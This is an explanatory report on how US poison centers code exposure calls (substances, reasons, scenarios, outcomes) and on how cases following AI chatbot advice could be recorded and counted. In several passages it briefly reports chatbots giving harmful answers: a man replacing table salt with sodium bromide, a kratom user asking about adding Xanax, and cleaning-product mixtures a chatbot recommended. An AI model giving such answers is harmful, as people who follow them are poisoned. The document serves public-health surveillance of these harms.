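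The center can still correct a closed case by sending the record again under the same case number, which overwrites the earlier version. It can do this until the association locks the whole year's data, usually in the summer or fall of the following year. The association locked the 2022 data on August 4, 2023, with nine cases still open. The father's call will reach the national database within minutes, but it will probably not appear in an annual report until December 2027.

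The main entries in the girl's record would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Age and weight | 3 years, 14 kg |
| Substance | The brand and strength of children's acetaminophen |
| Amount | 10 mL, marked "exact" |
| Route | Ingestion |
| Duration of exposure | Acute (eight hours or less) |
| Reason | Unintentional: therapeutic error |
| Scenario | Other incorrect dose |
| Clinical effect | Vomiting, unknown if related |
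| Management site | On site, outside a health care facility |
| Treatment | Observation only |
| Medical outcome | Minor effect |

The record would be the same if the father had misremembered the dose or heard it from a neighbor.

### Product codes and generic codes

The specialist first identifies the substance as exactly as she can. A product code stands for one product, often down to its brand, strength and form. Each product code belongs to one generic code, which covers a group of similar products. Generic codes are grouped into minor categories, minor categories into major ones, and major categories into pharmaceuticals and non-pharmaceuticals. A bottle of Clorox, for example, has its own product code, which falls under the generic code for hypochlorite bleaches, the minor category of bleaches, the major category of cleaning substances, and non-pharmaceuticals.

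Specialists must enter a generic code for every exposure, but a product code only when they can identify the product. If the father knows only that the bottle held children's acetaminophen, the specialist should not guess the brand. She may pick a strength arbitrarily if he knows the brand but not the strength. A researcher comparing how often different concentrations cause dosing mistakes would have to allow for these arbitrary choices.

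Some generic codes have no products listed under them. One example is the code for fumes from bleach mixed with an acid, because no company sells those fumes. The record of someone who breathed in chlorine after adding vinegar to bleach would therefore be easy to find by the generic code alone.

When a person has taken several substances, the manual requires centers to code the three that contributed most to the illness and encourages them to enter the rest. Medicines that the person was using but did not take at the time, and that probably played no part, belong only in the written notes.

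The product list has grown from more than 380,000 entries in 2014 to over 490,000 now. There were about 1,000 generic codes in 2014 and 1,115 active ones in 2022. The association has issued a later edition of the manual, so researchers should check individual codes against the current edition.

Outsiders cannot always use the full product codes. According to America's Poison Centers' *NPDS Frequently Asked Questions*, the association discloses brand names only to the brand's owner or to others with the owner's written permission. Researchers pay for the data and usually wait six to eight weeks after signing an agreement, or two weeks if they pay extra.

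### Reason and scenario

The reason code records why the exposure happened. The manual lists 19 codes, grouped into unintentional exposures, intentional exposures, adverse reactions and other causes. In 2024, 77.8% of human exposures were unintentional and 17.7% were intentional.

A therapeutic error is an unintentional departure from proper treatment that involves the wrong dose, medicine, person or route into the body. It includes using a non-drug substance as a home remedy. Unintentional misuse is the improper use of something other than a medicine, resulting in an exposure the person did not plan or foresee. Intentional misuse is deliberate improper use, such as taking extra medicine to make it work better, for any purpose except a psychotropic effect. If the person wanted to get high, the code is intentional abuse.

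These definitions depend on what the person meant to do. The father meant to give the right dose, so his mistake is a therapeutic error. If he had known that the box said 5 mL and given 10 mL anyway to bring the fever down faster, the definition of intentional misuse would fit better. The software would then show a warning, because it treats intentional misuse in a child under six as improbable, and the center would have to override it. This may be one reason intentional exposures round to 0.0% in that age group, although most small children who swallow things plainly do so by accident.

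Applied to other situations in which someone might follow or consult an AI answer engine, the rules would give roughly the following codes:

| What happened | Likely reason code |
|---|---|
| A toddler swallows his grandfather's tablets | Unintentional: general |
| Someone mixes bleach with another cleaner to make it stronger | Intentional misuse |
| That person's child breathes in the fumes | Unintentional: environmental |
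| Someone worries after eating an out-of-date yogurt but feels well | Unintentional: food poisoning |
| Someone tries an herbal product as directed and gets a rash | Adverse reaction: drug |
| Someone takes Xanax with kratom to get high | Intentional abuse |

If a person calls after eating the yogurt, the center records a human exposure, even though nothing is wrong. A call from the same person before eating it counts as a request for information. Needless calls prompted by an AI can therefore add to either total, depending on when the person became worried.

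Intent can be hard to code when someone mixes cleaning products. The manual classes deliberately combining two products for a stronger effect as intentional misuse, and mixing bleach and ammonia after misreading a label as unintentional misuse. Someone who mixes two cleaners because a chatbot recommended it fits both descriptions, since they combined the products on purpose but did not know the result was dangerous. Two careful specialists could reasonably code such a case differently.

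The case of the man who ate sodium bromide could have received one reason code and then another. When he arrived at the hospital, he said that his neighbor was poisoning him. Centers are supposed to code such a case as malicious even if they doubt the patient's mental stability. Once he explained that he had been replacing his table salt, intentional misuse would have been the better code. If a center had closed the case before hearing this explanation, the case would have stayed in the national data as malicious.

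The scenario code adds detail about how the exposure came about. Specialists must enter one for every therapeutic error, from a list of 16. Too large a dose can fall under several of them:

- If both parents gave the girl 5 mL without telling each other, the scenario is medication inadvertently given twice.
- If her father gave a second dose because he thought it was already due, the doses were too close together.
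- If he confused teaspoons with tablespoons, he mixed up the units of measure.
- If he simply believed that 10 mL was correct, as in the invented call, the scenario is "other incorrect dose".

The list of scenarios has its own code for a dose ten times too high because of a misplaced decimal point. Errors caused by a chatbot's wrong answers would therefore be spread across several codes, alongside ordinary mistakes of the same form. The list also has a code for errors that began with a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, but none for errors that began with advice from anywhere else.

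The scenario data are less complete for cases other than dosing errors. One scenario code covers toxic fumes from mixing products, which would suit many cases of bad cleaning advice. The manual's table lists this code under the heading "required", but the text says that scenarios are optional for everything except dosing errors. A researcher who counted only the cases with this code could easily miss mixtures that some centers had recorded only by substance.

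### Symptoms, place of care and outcome

Specialists also code one or more routes of exposure, such as swallowing, breathing in or skin contact. They then record every symptom, sign or abnormal test result using a list divided into nine groups, and mark each as related to the exposure, unrelated or of unknown relation. To call an effect related, they consider whether its timing and severity fit the reported exposure and whether the substance is known to cause it. According to the manual, "related" does not necessarily confirm causality.

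The management site field records where the patient received care. The patient may have stayed where they were, gone to a health care facility on the center's advice, or already been at one or on the way when the center heard of the case. Other and unknown sites have their own codes. In 2024, two-thirds of exposures needed no care away from the place where they happened. The field is useful for studying false reassurance because it separates patients whom the center sent to a hospital from those who were already there or on the way, although it does not record why someone arrived late.

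The last major field is the medical outcome, which has 11 possible values.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No effect | Followed; no symptoms from the exposure |
| Minor effect | Mild symptoms that usually pass quickly |
| Moderate effect | More pronounced or longer-lasting symptoms, usually needing treatment, but not life-threatening |
| Major effect | Life-threatening symptoms, or significant lasting disability or disfigurement |
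| Death | The exposure caused or contributed to the death |
| Not followed, nontoxic | The specialist expected no effect |
| Not followed, minimal effects possible | The specialist expected a minor effect at most |
| Unable to follow, potentially toxic | The center lost contact, and the exposure could have been serious |
| Unrelated effect | The exposure probably did not cause the symptoms |
| Confirmed nonexposure | Good evidence shows that the exposure never happened |
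| Death, indirect report | The center learned of the death from another source, such as a medical examiner |

If a poisoning means an exposure that made someone ill, the poisonings are the cases recorded as minor, moderate or major effects, plus the deaths. Their total is a minimum, because nobody knows how many of the people the centers did not follow became ill. It also depends on how specialists judge mild cases. The girl vomited once, on a day when she had a fever and had taken too much medicine. If the specialist marks the vomiting as "unknown if related", she can record a minor effect, and the girl counts as a poisoning. If the specialist blames the virus, she would record "no effect" or "unrelated effect", and the girl would not count.

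In 2024, major effects and deaths accounted for 1.8% of all exposures, or roughly 38,000 people. The share was 7.6% among intentional exposures and 0.3% among unintentional ones. Most dosing mistakes, including those that follow a wrong AI answer, would be among the 83% of exposures that were nontoxic or minimally toxic, or had at most a minor effect. Counting only major effects and deaths would be more reliable but would leave out most of these mistakes.

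### What stays at the local center

In addition to the codes, the specialist writes a free-text note in the center's medical record. The note must contain enough detail for a reviewer to check the codes. The national system receives the coded fields without the patient's name or other identifying details.

If the father mentions the chatbot, the specialist may put it in this note, but there is no national field for recording that someone consulted an AI. She might write that he "looked up dose with ChatGPT, was told 10 mL", or just "father thought dose was 10 mL", which is correct, shorter and enough to justify the code. Each center sets its own guidelines for these notes, and the association accepts that many will be brief.

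Researchers may be able to get some of the notes. The association can ask a center for copies with the patient's identity removed, for quality checks or public health purposes, and it lists case narratives among the data products it offers. A researcher could select all the therapeutic errors in small children from the coded data and then request the notes for a sample. The notes would show how often specialists mentioned a chatbot, but callers may have used one much more often.

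### How a new code is created

A product can reach the public before it is added to the coding list. Until then, specialists use the generic code that fits best, so the product's cases are grouped with those of similar products. Analysts at Micromedex, the company that maintains the list, update it continuously. During an outbreak or a chemical emergency, they can add a product for immediate use, according to America's Poison Centers. The association does not say how long an addition usually takes.

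Generic codes take more deliberation because they determine how everyone groups the data. A joint committee of poison center members and Micromedex staff maintains them. A useful code can arrive late. The centers did not begin using the committee's separate generic code for non-prescription fentanyl until October 30, 2019. According to research cited by Gummin and colleagues, by 2016 fentanyl was already involved in 95.3% of the US deaths recorded under the death certificate code for synthetic narcotics.

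A new code also creates a break in the data. The association added one for minor cannabinoids during 2022, so that year's count covered only part of the year. Earlier cases remain under older codes unless someone reassigns them, so cases of the new kind seem to start from zero on the day their code appears. Anyone who adds a code for a suspected AI-related hazard, such as a chemical that a chatbot has started to recommend, will also need to search the older codes before concluding that cases are rising.

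### How reliable the records are

The specialist has never seen the girl or the bottle. Almost everything in the record is based on what the father said, and he could be wrong about the amount or embarrassed about how it happened. According to the manual, nobody can fully verify a scenario over the telephone, and specialists may code one that they strongly suspect.

Some reported exposures never happened, as when a parent finds the missing pills under the sofa. Nationally, the centers recorded 5,082 confirmed nonexposures in 2024, or about 0.2% of reported human exposures. The share can be much higher for particular products. *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonist Cases Reported to United States Poison Centers, 2017–2022* covers cases involving a single drug from a group used for diabetes and weight loss. It excluded 246 confirmed nonexposures, about 4% of the initial records, and 24 unrelated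 effects, leaving 5,713 cases. Confirming a nonexposure requires good evidence, so other false alarms presumably remain in the data.

Many cases have no observed outcome. Gummin and colleagues report that in 2022 the centers made more than 2.5 million follow-up contacts but followed up only 44.4% of human exposures. This figure is uncertain, because the same report lists 19.6% of cases with one follow-up and 23.6% with several, a total of 43.2%. Gummin and colleagues note that the five record systems do not all count follow-ups in the same way.

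Skipping follow-up is often reasonable, because calling back every family whose child had licked a bar of soap would waste the specialists' time. But the specialist decides whether to follow up by predicting the outcome from the caller's account. If the father had said 10 mL when he had given far more, the center might have closed the case as harmless and never learned of its mistake.

Specialists also differ in how they code. *Intentional Recreational Abuse of Quetiapine Compared to Other Second-generation Antipsychotics*, a study of NPDS records on antipsychotic drugs, notes that coders may confuse misuse with abuse, or record one substance when the patient took two. The study also had very little information on doses. According to the study, such errors should affect all the drugs about equally, so comparisons between them still hold. This reasoning is fair for drugs that the same people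 recorded under the same rules. It would be weaker for comparing callers who had used a chatbot with callers who had not, because the two groups might describe their mistakes differently.

When one group is much larger than another, a small error rate in the larger group can greatly distort the count for the smaller one. In 2024 there were about 1.63 million unintentional exposures and 370,000 intentional ones. Suppose, for illustration, that specialists had wrongly coded about 33,000 unintentional exposures as intentional. Those cases would equal only 2% of the unintentional total but nearly 9% of the intentional total.

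Software catches some errors before they enter the database. It rejects impossible combinations, such as a patient on a breathing tube whom the center managed at home, and flags unlikely ones, such as a suicide attempt by a six-year-old. It cannot detect a wrong code that is plausible, so it would accept either "medication given twice" or "other incorrect dose" for the girl.

A person who reads the call notes can find more coding errors. In *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths*, specialists checked each call's substance and exposure codes against the notes and corrected those that did not match. This shows whether the codes match the first specialist's notes, but not whether the caller's account was true. To check the account, a researcher would need hospital charts or blood tests, which exist mainly for sicker patients. To measure how much coders differ,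 two specialists would have to code the same recorded calls separately. A study of AI-related dosing errors would need this double coding most for the reason and scenario fields, where the same facts can fit more than one code.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. In the record of the father's call, the substance, age and amount are probably right, because he was holding the bottle and knew his daughter. Those fields can be used to count young children who received too much acetaminophen. The recorded reason he gave that amount depends more than any other part of the record on his candor and the specialist's choice of words.

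### Registers in France and Germany

France's eight poison centers also enter their cases into a shared information system, and Anses, the national agency for food, environmental and workplace safety, uses those cases to look for new hazards. This arrangement is the closest to the NPDS, but the French centers have their own product database and coding rules, so French and American counts are not directly comparable.

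Germany has relied on regional poison centers and on a legal duty for doctors to report certain poisonings to the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. It planned to start a national poisoning register in 2026. A duty to report can capture cases in which the doctor never called a poison center, but only if doctors comply. A new register has no earlier years for comparison, while the American system has more than 83 million records going back to 1983, including many years before people could ask chatbots about doses.

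## Recording that an AI was consulted before an exposure

As of early December 2026, no poison center or national register appears to have a code, a field or an announced project for recording that someone consulted an AI. The American Association of Poison Control Centers' 2014 coding manual defines about 50 fields, but none for where a person got advice. That edition predates ChatGPT, and some centers may since have started unpublished tallies. US hospital toxicologists keep a separate registry of the patients they see. Its core form, the American College of Medical Toxicology's *ToxIC Data Collection Form Version 7.8.8* (2024), covers housing, military service and drug shortages, but not AI use.

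For now, an exposure that follows AI advice enters the US data as an ordinary case. A wrong dose is recorded under the medicine as a therapeutic error, and a dangerous cleaning mixture is recorded under its fumes as some kind of misuse. The AI is mentioned only in the free-text note, if at all. If someone reads a dangerous answer and calls a poison center before acting on it, the center records only a request for information. The hospital toxicologists' form includes "perceived dietary, wellness, or lifestyle benefits" among its reasons for taking a substance. This would fit the man who replaced his table salt with bromide, but it doesn't show where he got the idea.

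### Why ChatGPT should not have a product code

Product codes identify what a person swallowed, breathed in or touched. An AI is a source of information, so a product code for ChatGPT would not suit these cases, even though America's Poison Centers can have new products added for immediate use in an emergency.

Specialists have to rank the substances in a case by how much each contributed to the patient's condition, and ChatGPT has no dose or route into the body. Listing it as a substance would also make a case with one medicine count as a two-substance case, excluding it from any study limited to single-substance exposures. The manual already bars specialists from a similar practice, using the codes for manufacturers' emergency telephone numbers, because those codes give no information about the substance.

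If ChatGPT counted as a brand, the association's rules on brand names would also require researchers to get OpenAI's written permission before studying harm from it.

### A scenario code, a national field or a local field

| | Scenario code | National field | Local "Free Area" field |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would take | A new value in an existing list | A change to every center's record system | A decision by one center |
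| Cases covered | Mainly dosing errors, for which a scenario is compulsory | All exposures | All exposures at centers that take part |
| Could it record an AI consulted after the exposure? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main weakness | Competes with the code for the error itself | Slow and costly to introduce | Centers may use the same field for different things |

A scenario code, which describes the events that led to an exposure, seems to suit AI advice, but specialists normally enter only one per case. For the father who gave 10 mL of acetaminophen instead of 5, they would have to choose between "other incorrect dose" and "followed AI advice", and a researcher would want both. The manual makes an exception for mistakes by doctors, nurses and pharmacists, which specialists usually record with a second code for the error itself. The association could make the same exception for AI. Even then, scenarios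 would remain optional for most cases other than dosing errors, so a blank could mean that AI played no part or that nobody asked. The code also could not cover false reassurance that a mother reads after her toddler has swallowed tablets, because that advice did not lead to the exposure.

A separate national field would avoid these problems if specialists could answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no". The NPDS already has one yes/no field that specialists must complete for every case, which shows whether the call came under a center's contract with a company. If the AI field worked the same way, a specialist who had not asked about AI would have to enter "no". The hospital toxicologists' form has a better model in its question about medication errors. The toxicologist answers yes, no or unknown, and only a "yes" leads to further questions about the type of error, the treatment and the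 severity.

A national field would also allow quick warnings. According to America's Poison Centers' *Analytical Products*, clients can define the kind of case they want the system to look for and receive reports as often as daily. A health agency could ask for every case that combined AI advice with a particular chemical, and might notice when people in different states had followed the same bad answer. The obstacle is getting the software changed. Under the 2014 rules, the companies that supply the record systems pay for any changes the association requires, so they have little reason to make them quickly.

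A center that doesn't want to wait could use what the manual calls the Free Area. This consists of seven fields whose meaning each center decides for itself. Each field holds a single whole number from 1 to 32,767, so a specialist cannot type "ChatGPT" into it, but a center could agree on a key:

- 1: no AI consulted
- 2: AI consulted before the exposure
- 3: AI consulted after the exposure
- 4: both
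- 5: the caller does not know
- blank: nobody asked

A second field could hold a number for the AI product, and a third could show whether the person followed the answer. Centers could pool their results if they used the same fields and the same key to the numbers. Otherwise, a 2 might mean AI advice in Denver's records and something unrelated in Atlanta's. A few centers should probably try this for a year and ask for a national field only if the answers prove reliable.

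### What the specialist would ask

The questions have to be short enough for a telephone call and must not suggest an answer. One possible set, worded for a child who has taken too much medicine, is:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| "Lots of people look things up first. Did you look this up anywhere, or ask anyone?" | Nothing yet |
| "Was any of that from a chatbot like ChatGPT, or from the AI summary above the search results?" | Yes, no, does not know, not asked |
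| "Was that before or after she took it?" | Before, after, both |
| "Which one did you use?" | The product |
| "What answer did you get? Could you read it to me?" | The main instruction, and whether the caller read it out or remembered it |
| "Did you do that, or something different?" | Followed, partly followed, not followed |

Most callers would hear only the first two questions. The first is broad because callers may take "Did you get this from AI?" as an accusation. The second has to mention search summaries because many people would describe reading one as googling. In an Agence France-Presse report carried by Noovo Info, the director of the Paris poison center said that at least half of callers mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. His figure doesn't separate callers who had read an AI answer from those who had read an ordinary web page.

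The questions also have to be about the specific exposure. About a quarter of US adults had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, according to a late 2025 Gallup poll reported by AP. If specialists asked only whether callers used AI for health advice, about one in four would probably say yes even if AI had nothing to do with any of the exposures.

The last question needs a "partly followed" option because some AI answers contain no clear instruction. UVA Health's *Instead of AI Try Poison Control* warns that AI seems to speak directly to users, which makes them think the advice is personal. Someone may therefore act on a general statement that a chatbot never offered as advice, as the man who ate bromide may have done.

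Callers will rarely know which version of a model they used, and many will misremember what they read. A specialist can partly solve this by asking them to save the conversation, which takes a few seconds and preserves the best evidence for anyone who later judges the case. The caller may also not be the person who consulted the AI. A nurse who calls from an emergency department about an unconscious patient usually can't say whether the patient consulted one, and the specialist should then enter "does not know" instead of "no".

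### Before or after the exposure

Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a 32-year-old woman in New Jersey who took her husband's antidepressant by mistake. She asked an AI platform what to do, and it advised her to call the Poison Help line. Within minutes she was talking to specialists, who considered the medicine and the stage of her pregnancy before deciding what she should do.

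A field that showed only "AI consulted: yes" would group a woman who asked an AI after her exposure with someone who took the wrong medicine because a chatbot recommended it. The answer she got came too late to cause the exposure and probably got her to expert help sooner, although a reassuring answer might have delayed her care. The people in France who called about an out-of-date yogurt after an AI answer frightened them would also be recorded as "yes". If most callers who use AI do so after the exposure, a count that ignored the order would mainly measure how people decide whether to call.

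A researcher studying delay also needs to know when the exposure, the AI consultation and the call happened. If a toddler swallows tablets at 6:00, his mother asks a chatbot at 6:10 and she calls the center at 9:00, the answer may have delayed her call by nearly three hours. If she calls at 6:15, it delayed her by five minutes at most. The NPDS stores when the call began but has no field for when the exposure happened, and according to the manual, the two may fall on different days or even in different years. The specialist normally asks for the time of the exposure anyway, because treatment depends on it, but records it only in the note.

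A person can consult an AI partway through an exposure. Sam Nelson had already taken kratom when he asked ChatGPT about adding Xanax, so the answer came after one substance and possibly before another. The man who ate bromide for three months could have consulted ChatGPT again at any point in that time. A workable rule would be to record "before" if the person took any of the substance, or any further substance, after reading the answer, and to explain the other details in the note.

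### How many of the flagged cases would be right

Suppose specialists ask these questions on 10,000 exposure calls, and in 100 of them the person followed AI advice. Sensitivity is the share of those 100 calls that the questions flag, and specificity is the share of the other 9,900 that they leave unflagged.

With a sensitivity of 70%, the center flags 70 of the 100 true cases and misses 30, perhaps because the callers forgot or were embarrassed. With a specificity of 98%, it wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 calls, which is 198. Some of these callers may have confused the order of events or looked up something else that day, and specialists will sometimes have clicked the wrong box. Of the 268 flagged calls, only 70, or 26%, are flagged correctly. Most flags are wrong even with a specificity of 98% because calls without AI advice outnumber calls with it by 99 to 1.

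Anyone who took the flags at face value would report that 2.68% of callers had followed AI advice, when the truth is 1%. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented center, this gives

(0.0268 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0068 ÷ 0.68 = 0.01

The numerator subtracts the 2% of calls that would be flagged even if nobody had followed AI advice. The denominator is the flag rate among true cases (70%) minus the rate among all other calls (2%). The correction recovers the total of 100 cases, but it cannot show which of the 268 flagged calls are true cases.

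It works only if the center knows how accurate its questions are. The next table shows what the same 268 flags would imply if the center had misjudged one of the two numbers.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated cases in 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 98% (both correct) | 100 |
| 60% | 98% | 117 |
| 80% | 98% | 87 |
| 70% | 99% | 243 |
| 70% | 98.5% | 172 |
| 70% | 97.5% | 27 |
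| 70% | 97% | −48 |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity changes the estimate by less than a fifth, but an error of one point in specificity more than doubles it or produces an impossible negative value.

Measuring specificity that precisely takes a lot of work. Suppose the center examined 500 calls in which it had established that nobody followed AI advice, and found that ten had been wrongly flagged. The measured specificity would be 98%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 96.4% to 98.9%, and the estimated number of cases would range from below zero to about 230. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point either way would take about 3,000 such calls, and the estimated number of cases could still be from 27 to 172.

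Checking the flagged calls would be more practical. The center's staff could call back all 268 people, ask about the order of events and, where possible, look at the saved conversation. If they confirmed 70 cases, the false flags would drop out, and dividing 70 by the sensitivity of 0.70 would give an estimate of 100 cases. Sensitivity would remain uncertain because the 30 missed cases are scattered among 9,732 unflagged calls, and reviewing 1,000 of those calls would find only about three. But the estimate depends less on sensitivity, and the center would also have confirmed cases that experts could examine one by one.

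### Searching the notes

A cheaper approach is to search the notes that specialists already write, without changing the call. The first difficulty is obtaining the notes, because member centers decide whether to supply them, according to America's Poison Centers. Centers that agree may differ from those that refuse, for example in how fully they write up their calls.

A keyword search is the simplest method. Poison center researchers already search notes for fragments such as "osm", which finds mentions of osmolality, a blood measurement that can point to toxic alcohols. "ChatGPT" would be a good search term because it rarely means anything else, although the search would need to allow for spellings such as "chat GPT". Searching for "AI" would produce false matches, because those letters appear in "pain" and "daily" and the abbreviation can also stand for aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart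 valve. "Claude" could match a patient's name.

A keyword search also cannot distinguish "gave 10 mL because ChatGPT said so" from "gave 10 mL, then checked ChatGPT" or "did not use ChatGPT". Injury researchers face the same problem with facts that appear only in doctors' notes, such as whether an injured cyclist wore a helmet. *Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status* explains that older language software needs time-consuming preparation to handle spelling mistakes and negatives, while a large language model can work from a written instruction without labeled examples.

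Nobody appears to have published a search of poison center notes for mentions of chatbots, by either method. The nearest evidence is about drug use. *Enhancing Substance Use Detection in Clinical Notes with Large Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Salimian and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a model could find drug use in patients' records. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a search finds with the share of its results that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored at least 0.95 for most individual substances but 0.815 for misuse of prescription opioids. Finding a chatbot's name in a note resembles finding a drug's name, but deciding whether the person acted on the chatbot's answer is more like judging misuse. A search for cases where someone acted on AI advice would therefore probably do worse than a search for mentions of AI.

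In *Use of large language models to optimize poison center charting*, Matsler, Pepin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 transcripts of poison center calls from hospitals. The model summarized each call and put details such as test results and treatments into tables. Seven trained reviewers judged 80% of the summaries good enough for the medical record, and 91% of the details in the tables were correct. The study was small, and the reviewers changed some of their scores when they unknowingly graded three cases a second time.

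This approach could find AI advice that a caller mentioned but the specialist never wrote down. However, the calls in the study came from hospitals, and a doctor or nurse would state the relevant details clearly. A frightened parent may mention a chatbot halfway through a sentence about something else. Matsler and colleagues also report that adding or deleting a word or phrase often fixed the errors they found. That is encouraging for a medical summary, but here a missing or mistakenly added "not" or "before" could change whether the record shows that an AI was consulted before the exposure.

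Software can find only what is in the text. If specialists note the AI in one out of ten cases where someone consulted one, even a perfect search of their notes will miss the other nine. Searching call transcripts instead will still miss every caller who did not mention the AI unprompted. A search is therefore a cheap way to collect examples and test the wording of questions, but it can't replace asking callers whether an AI was consulted.

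### Time, embarrassment and the news

Centers may not have time to ask these questions. If the first two took 20 seconds per call, asking them for all 2.09 million human exposures in 2024 would have taken about 11,600 hours, or roughly six full-time jobs across the country. Staff could find that time on average, but not at every hour. Noovo Info reports that the Marseille center receives 40 calls an hour on busy evenings, when the questions would take more than 13 minutes of staff time per hour. If many people called because AI had frightened them, staff would have the least time to ask the questions when the answers were most useful.

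In an emergency, such as when a child is struggling to breathe, specialists should wait to ask about chatbots until they have given their advice or until a follow-up call. If they skipped the questions in urgent cases, most of the missing data would be about the most serious injuries, which a study of harm most needs to cover. Part of the subject may still need to come up early in the call, because a caller who has already tried to treat the patient on an AI's advice, for example by making a child vomit, needs to tell the specialist at once.

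Centers could save time by asking about AI use on a random tenth of calls. In 2024 this would still have covered about 209,000 exposures, including about 2,100 people who followed AI advice at the invented rate of 1%. A trial on the online tool webPOISONCONTROL would take no specialist time. According to the National Capital Poison Center's *About webPOISONCONTROL data*, the tool has handled more than 1.2 million exposures and already has a box for people who are only trying it out. But it accepts only unintentional exposures to a single substance and excludes pregnant women, so it would not have covered the man who ate bromide, Sam Nelson or the woman in New Jersey. Its users may also be more likely than callers to have asked a chatbot.

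Embarrassment is harder to allow for. Some callers to the Paris center apologize for bothering staff over something that seems harmless. It must be harder for a parent to admit giving a child a dose that a chatbot suggested, particularly when poison centers have publicly advised against relying on AI. Poison Help's *AI Medical Diagnosis* warns that AI cannot be relied on for accurate poisoning information, and the medical director quoted by Lassen News says that AI assistants cannot safely evaluate an exposure. These warnings may well be good advice, but they also give callers a reason to say only "I read it online." Introducing the question with "lots of people look things up first" should make it easier to answer honestly, though it may also lead a few people to say they looked something up when they did not.

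Publicity could distort the trend even if each year's data looked reasonable. After a widely reported death, more callers would mention AI without prompting, and specialists would ask about it more persistently. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 calls involve someone who followed AI advice, both before and after the publicity, but sensitivity rises from 50% to 80% and specificity slips from 98% to 97%. Flagged calls would rise by 52%, from 248 to 377, with no real increase in people following AI advice. To limit this, centers would have to use the same wording on the same random share of calls every year and keep "not asked" separate from "no". They would also have to repeat the callbacks each year, because accuracy measured before the publicity would no longer apply.

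## Poisonings that never reach a poison center

Even a perfect question about chatbots would reach only people who call a poison center, and many don't. According to the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that compiles injury statistics, poisoning killed 75,791 people in the US in 2024, and nonfatal poisoning led to nearly 1.8 million emergency department visits in 2023. Poison centers recorded about 38,000 major effects and deaths in 2024, about half the number of poisoning deaths on death certificates. Two-thirds of the 2.09 million people in the centers' exposure records stayed where they were, so at most about 700,000 went elsewhere for care.

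### Why the totals don't give a reporting rate

Dividing the 2.09 million exposures reported to poison centers by 1.8 million emergency visits gives an impossible reporting rate of 116%, because most of the exposures never led to a hospital visit. Counting only the 700,000 that did gives a more plausible 39%, but the two groups still differ. About 40% of the exposures involve children aged five or younger, while adults aged 19 and over account for 91% of nonfatal poisonings and 99% of deaths. Most of the deaths are drug overdoses, which have little in common with a toddler swallowing shampoo.

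Counts also differ in how they define poisoning. *Forging a Poison Prevention and Control System* (2004), by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, notes that there is no generally accepted definition. Many counts leave out dosing errors and the side effects of medicines, while others include cases that few people would call poisoning. When the Institute pooled surveys of poisoning visits to US doctors, clinics and emergency departments from 1997 to 2001, venomous animals and plants accounted for 21% of the visits, and insect bites were the most common reason patients gave for coming.

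The number of poisonings counted depends heavily on the definition used. Krajewski and Friedman (2015), in *Hospital outcomes and economic costs from poisoning cases in Illinois*, examined the bills of patients treated in the state's hospitals in 2010. Their broad definition covered 425,491 patients and included alcohol, drug dependence and harm from medicines taken correctly, even if poisoning was not the main diagnosis. The definitions used in four national surveys, applied to the same bills, missed between 61% and 91% of these patients.

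In the same year, the Illinois Poison Center handled 20,027 exposure calls about patients treated at hospitals with emergency departments (Friedman, Krajewski and colleagues, 2014, *The association between U.S. Poison Center assistance and length of stay*). The table divides those calls by the number of patients under each definition.

| Definition of poisoning | Illinois hospital patients, 2010 | Poison center calls as a share |
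|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and Friedman's broad definition | 425,491 | 5% |
| National survey of emergency and outpatient departments | about 167,000 | 12% |
| National injury surveillance system | about 56,000 | 36% |
| National survey of hospital discharges | about 41,000 | 49% |
| National household interview survey | about 37,000 | 55% |

The number of calls is the same in every row, so the apparent reporting rate varies from 5% to 55% only because the definition changes. The household survey's definition is the narrowest because it requires both a diagnosis and a code for the external cause of the poisoning, and only 36% of the patients had a cause code.

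Poison centers' own estimates of what they miss have similar problems. The National Capital Poison Center's *Infographic supporting information* estimates that between 40.1% and 59.5% of exposures go unreported, or 4,000 to 9,000 a day. The higher figure comes from comparing the centers' 2011 hospital cases involving drugs with an average of 1.2 million emergency visits a year for drug poisoning. The lower figure comes from comparing 2003 calls with the Institute of Medicine's estimate of more than 4 million poisoning episodes a year. That estimate seems to be the sum of 1.7 million cases that poison centers managed by telephone and 2.3 million that doctors and hospitals treated. If so, it leaves out everyone who was exposed at home and didn't contact a poison center, doctor or hospital, and most cases of false reassurance would be among them.

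### Looking up known cases one by one

A more reliable method is to start with people known to have been poisoned and look for each of them in the poison center's records. *Comparing Confirmed Sodium Nitrite Suicide Deaths With Poison Center Surveillance Estimates* (Bloom, Sharpe and colleagues, 2024) did this for 36 deaths that medical examiners in two parts of New York State had confirmed. Only one had a poison center record that named the right substance. Thirty-one people were already dead when found. The correctly recorded case was among the five who reached a hospital. Of the other four, one was recorded under a different drug and three had no record that the researchers could find. The match rate of 2.8% is close to an earlier result for all kinds of poisoning in New York City, cited in the same paper, in which the poison center's database included 2.4% of the deaths that medical examiners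 attributed to poisoning.

Nationally, death certificates recorded 51,966 poisoning deaths in 2014, while poison centers directly recorded 1,559, or 3% of that number. Coverage of children's deaths is better but far from complete. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Identifying Fatal Child Poisonings* found about four times as many poisoning deaths among people under 18 on death certificates as in poison center data from 2005 to 2020.

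Matching is harder for people who survive, because poison centers and hospitals don't share a patient number. Friedman and colleagues linked records in Illinois by hospital, age, sex, date and type of substance. They found 1,802 pairs that agreed on everything, 456 more whose dates differed by a day, and another 2,710 when they allowed the substance to differ. The total of 4,968 was less than half of the 10,272 patients whom the poison center had recorded as admitted. The pairs with different substances made up more than half of that total, and some of them may have combined the records of two people of the same age and sex who arrived at the same hospital on the same day.

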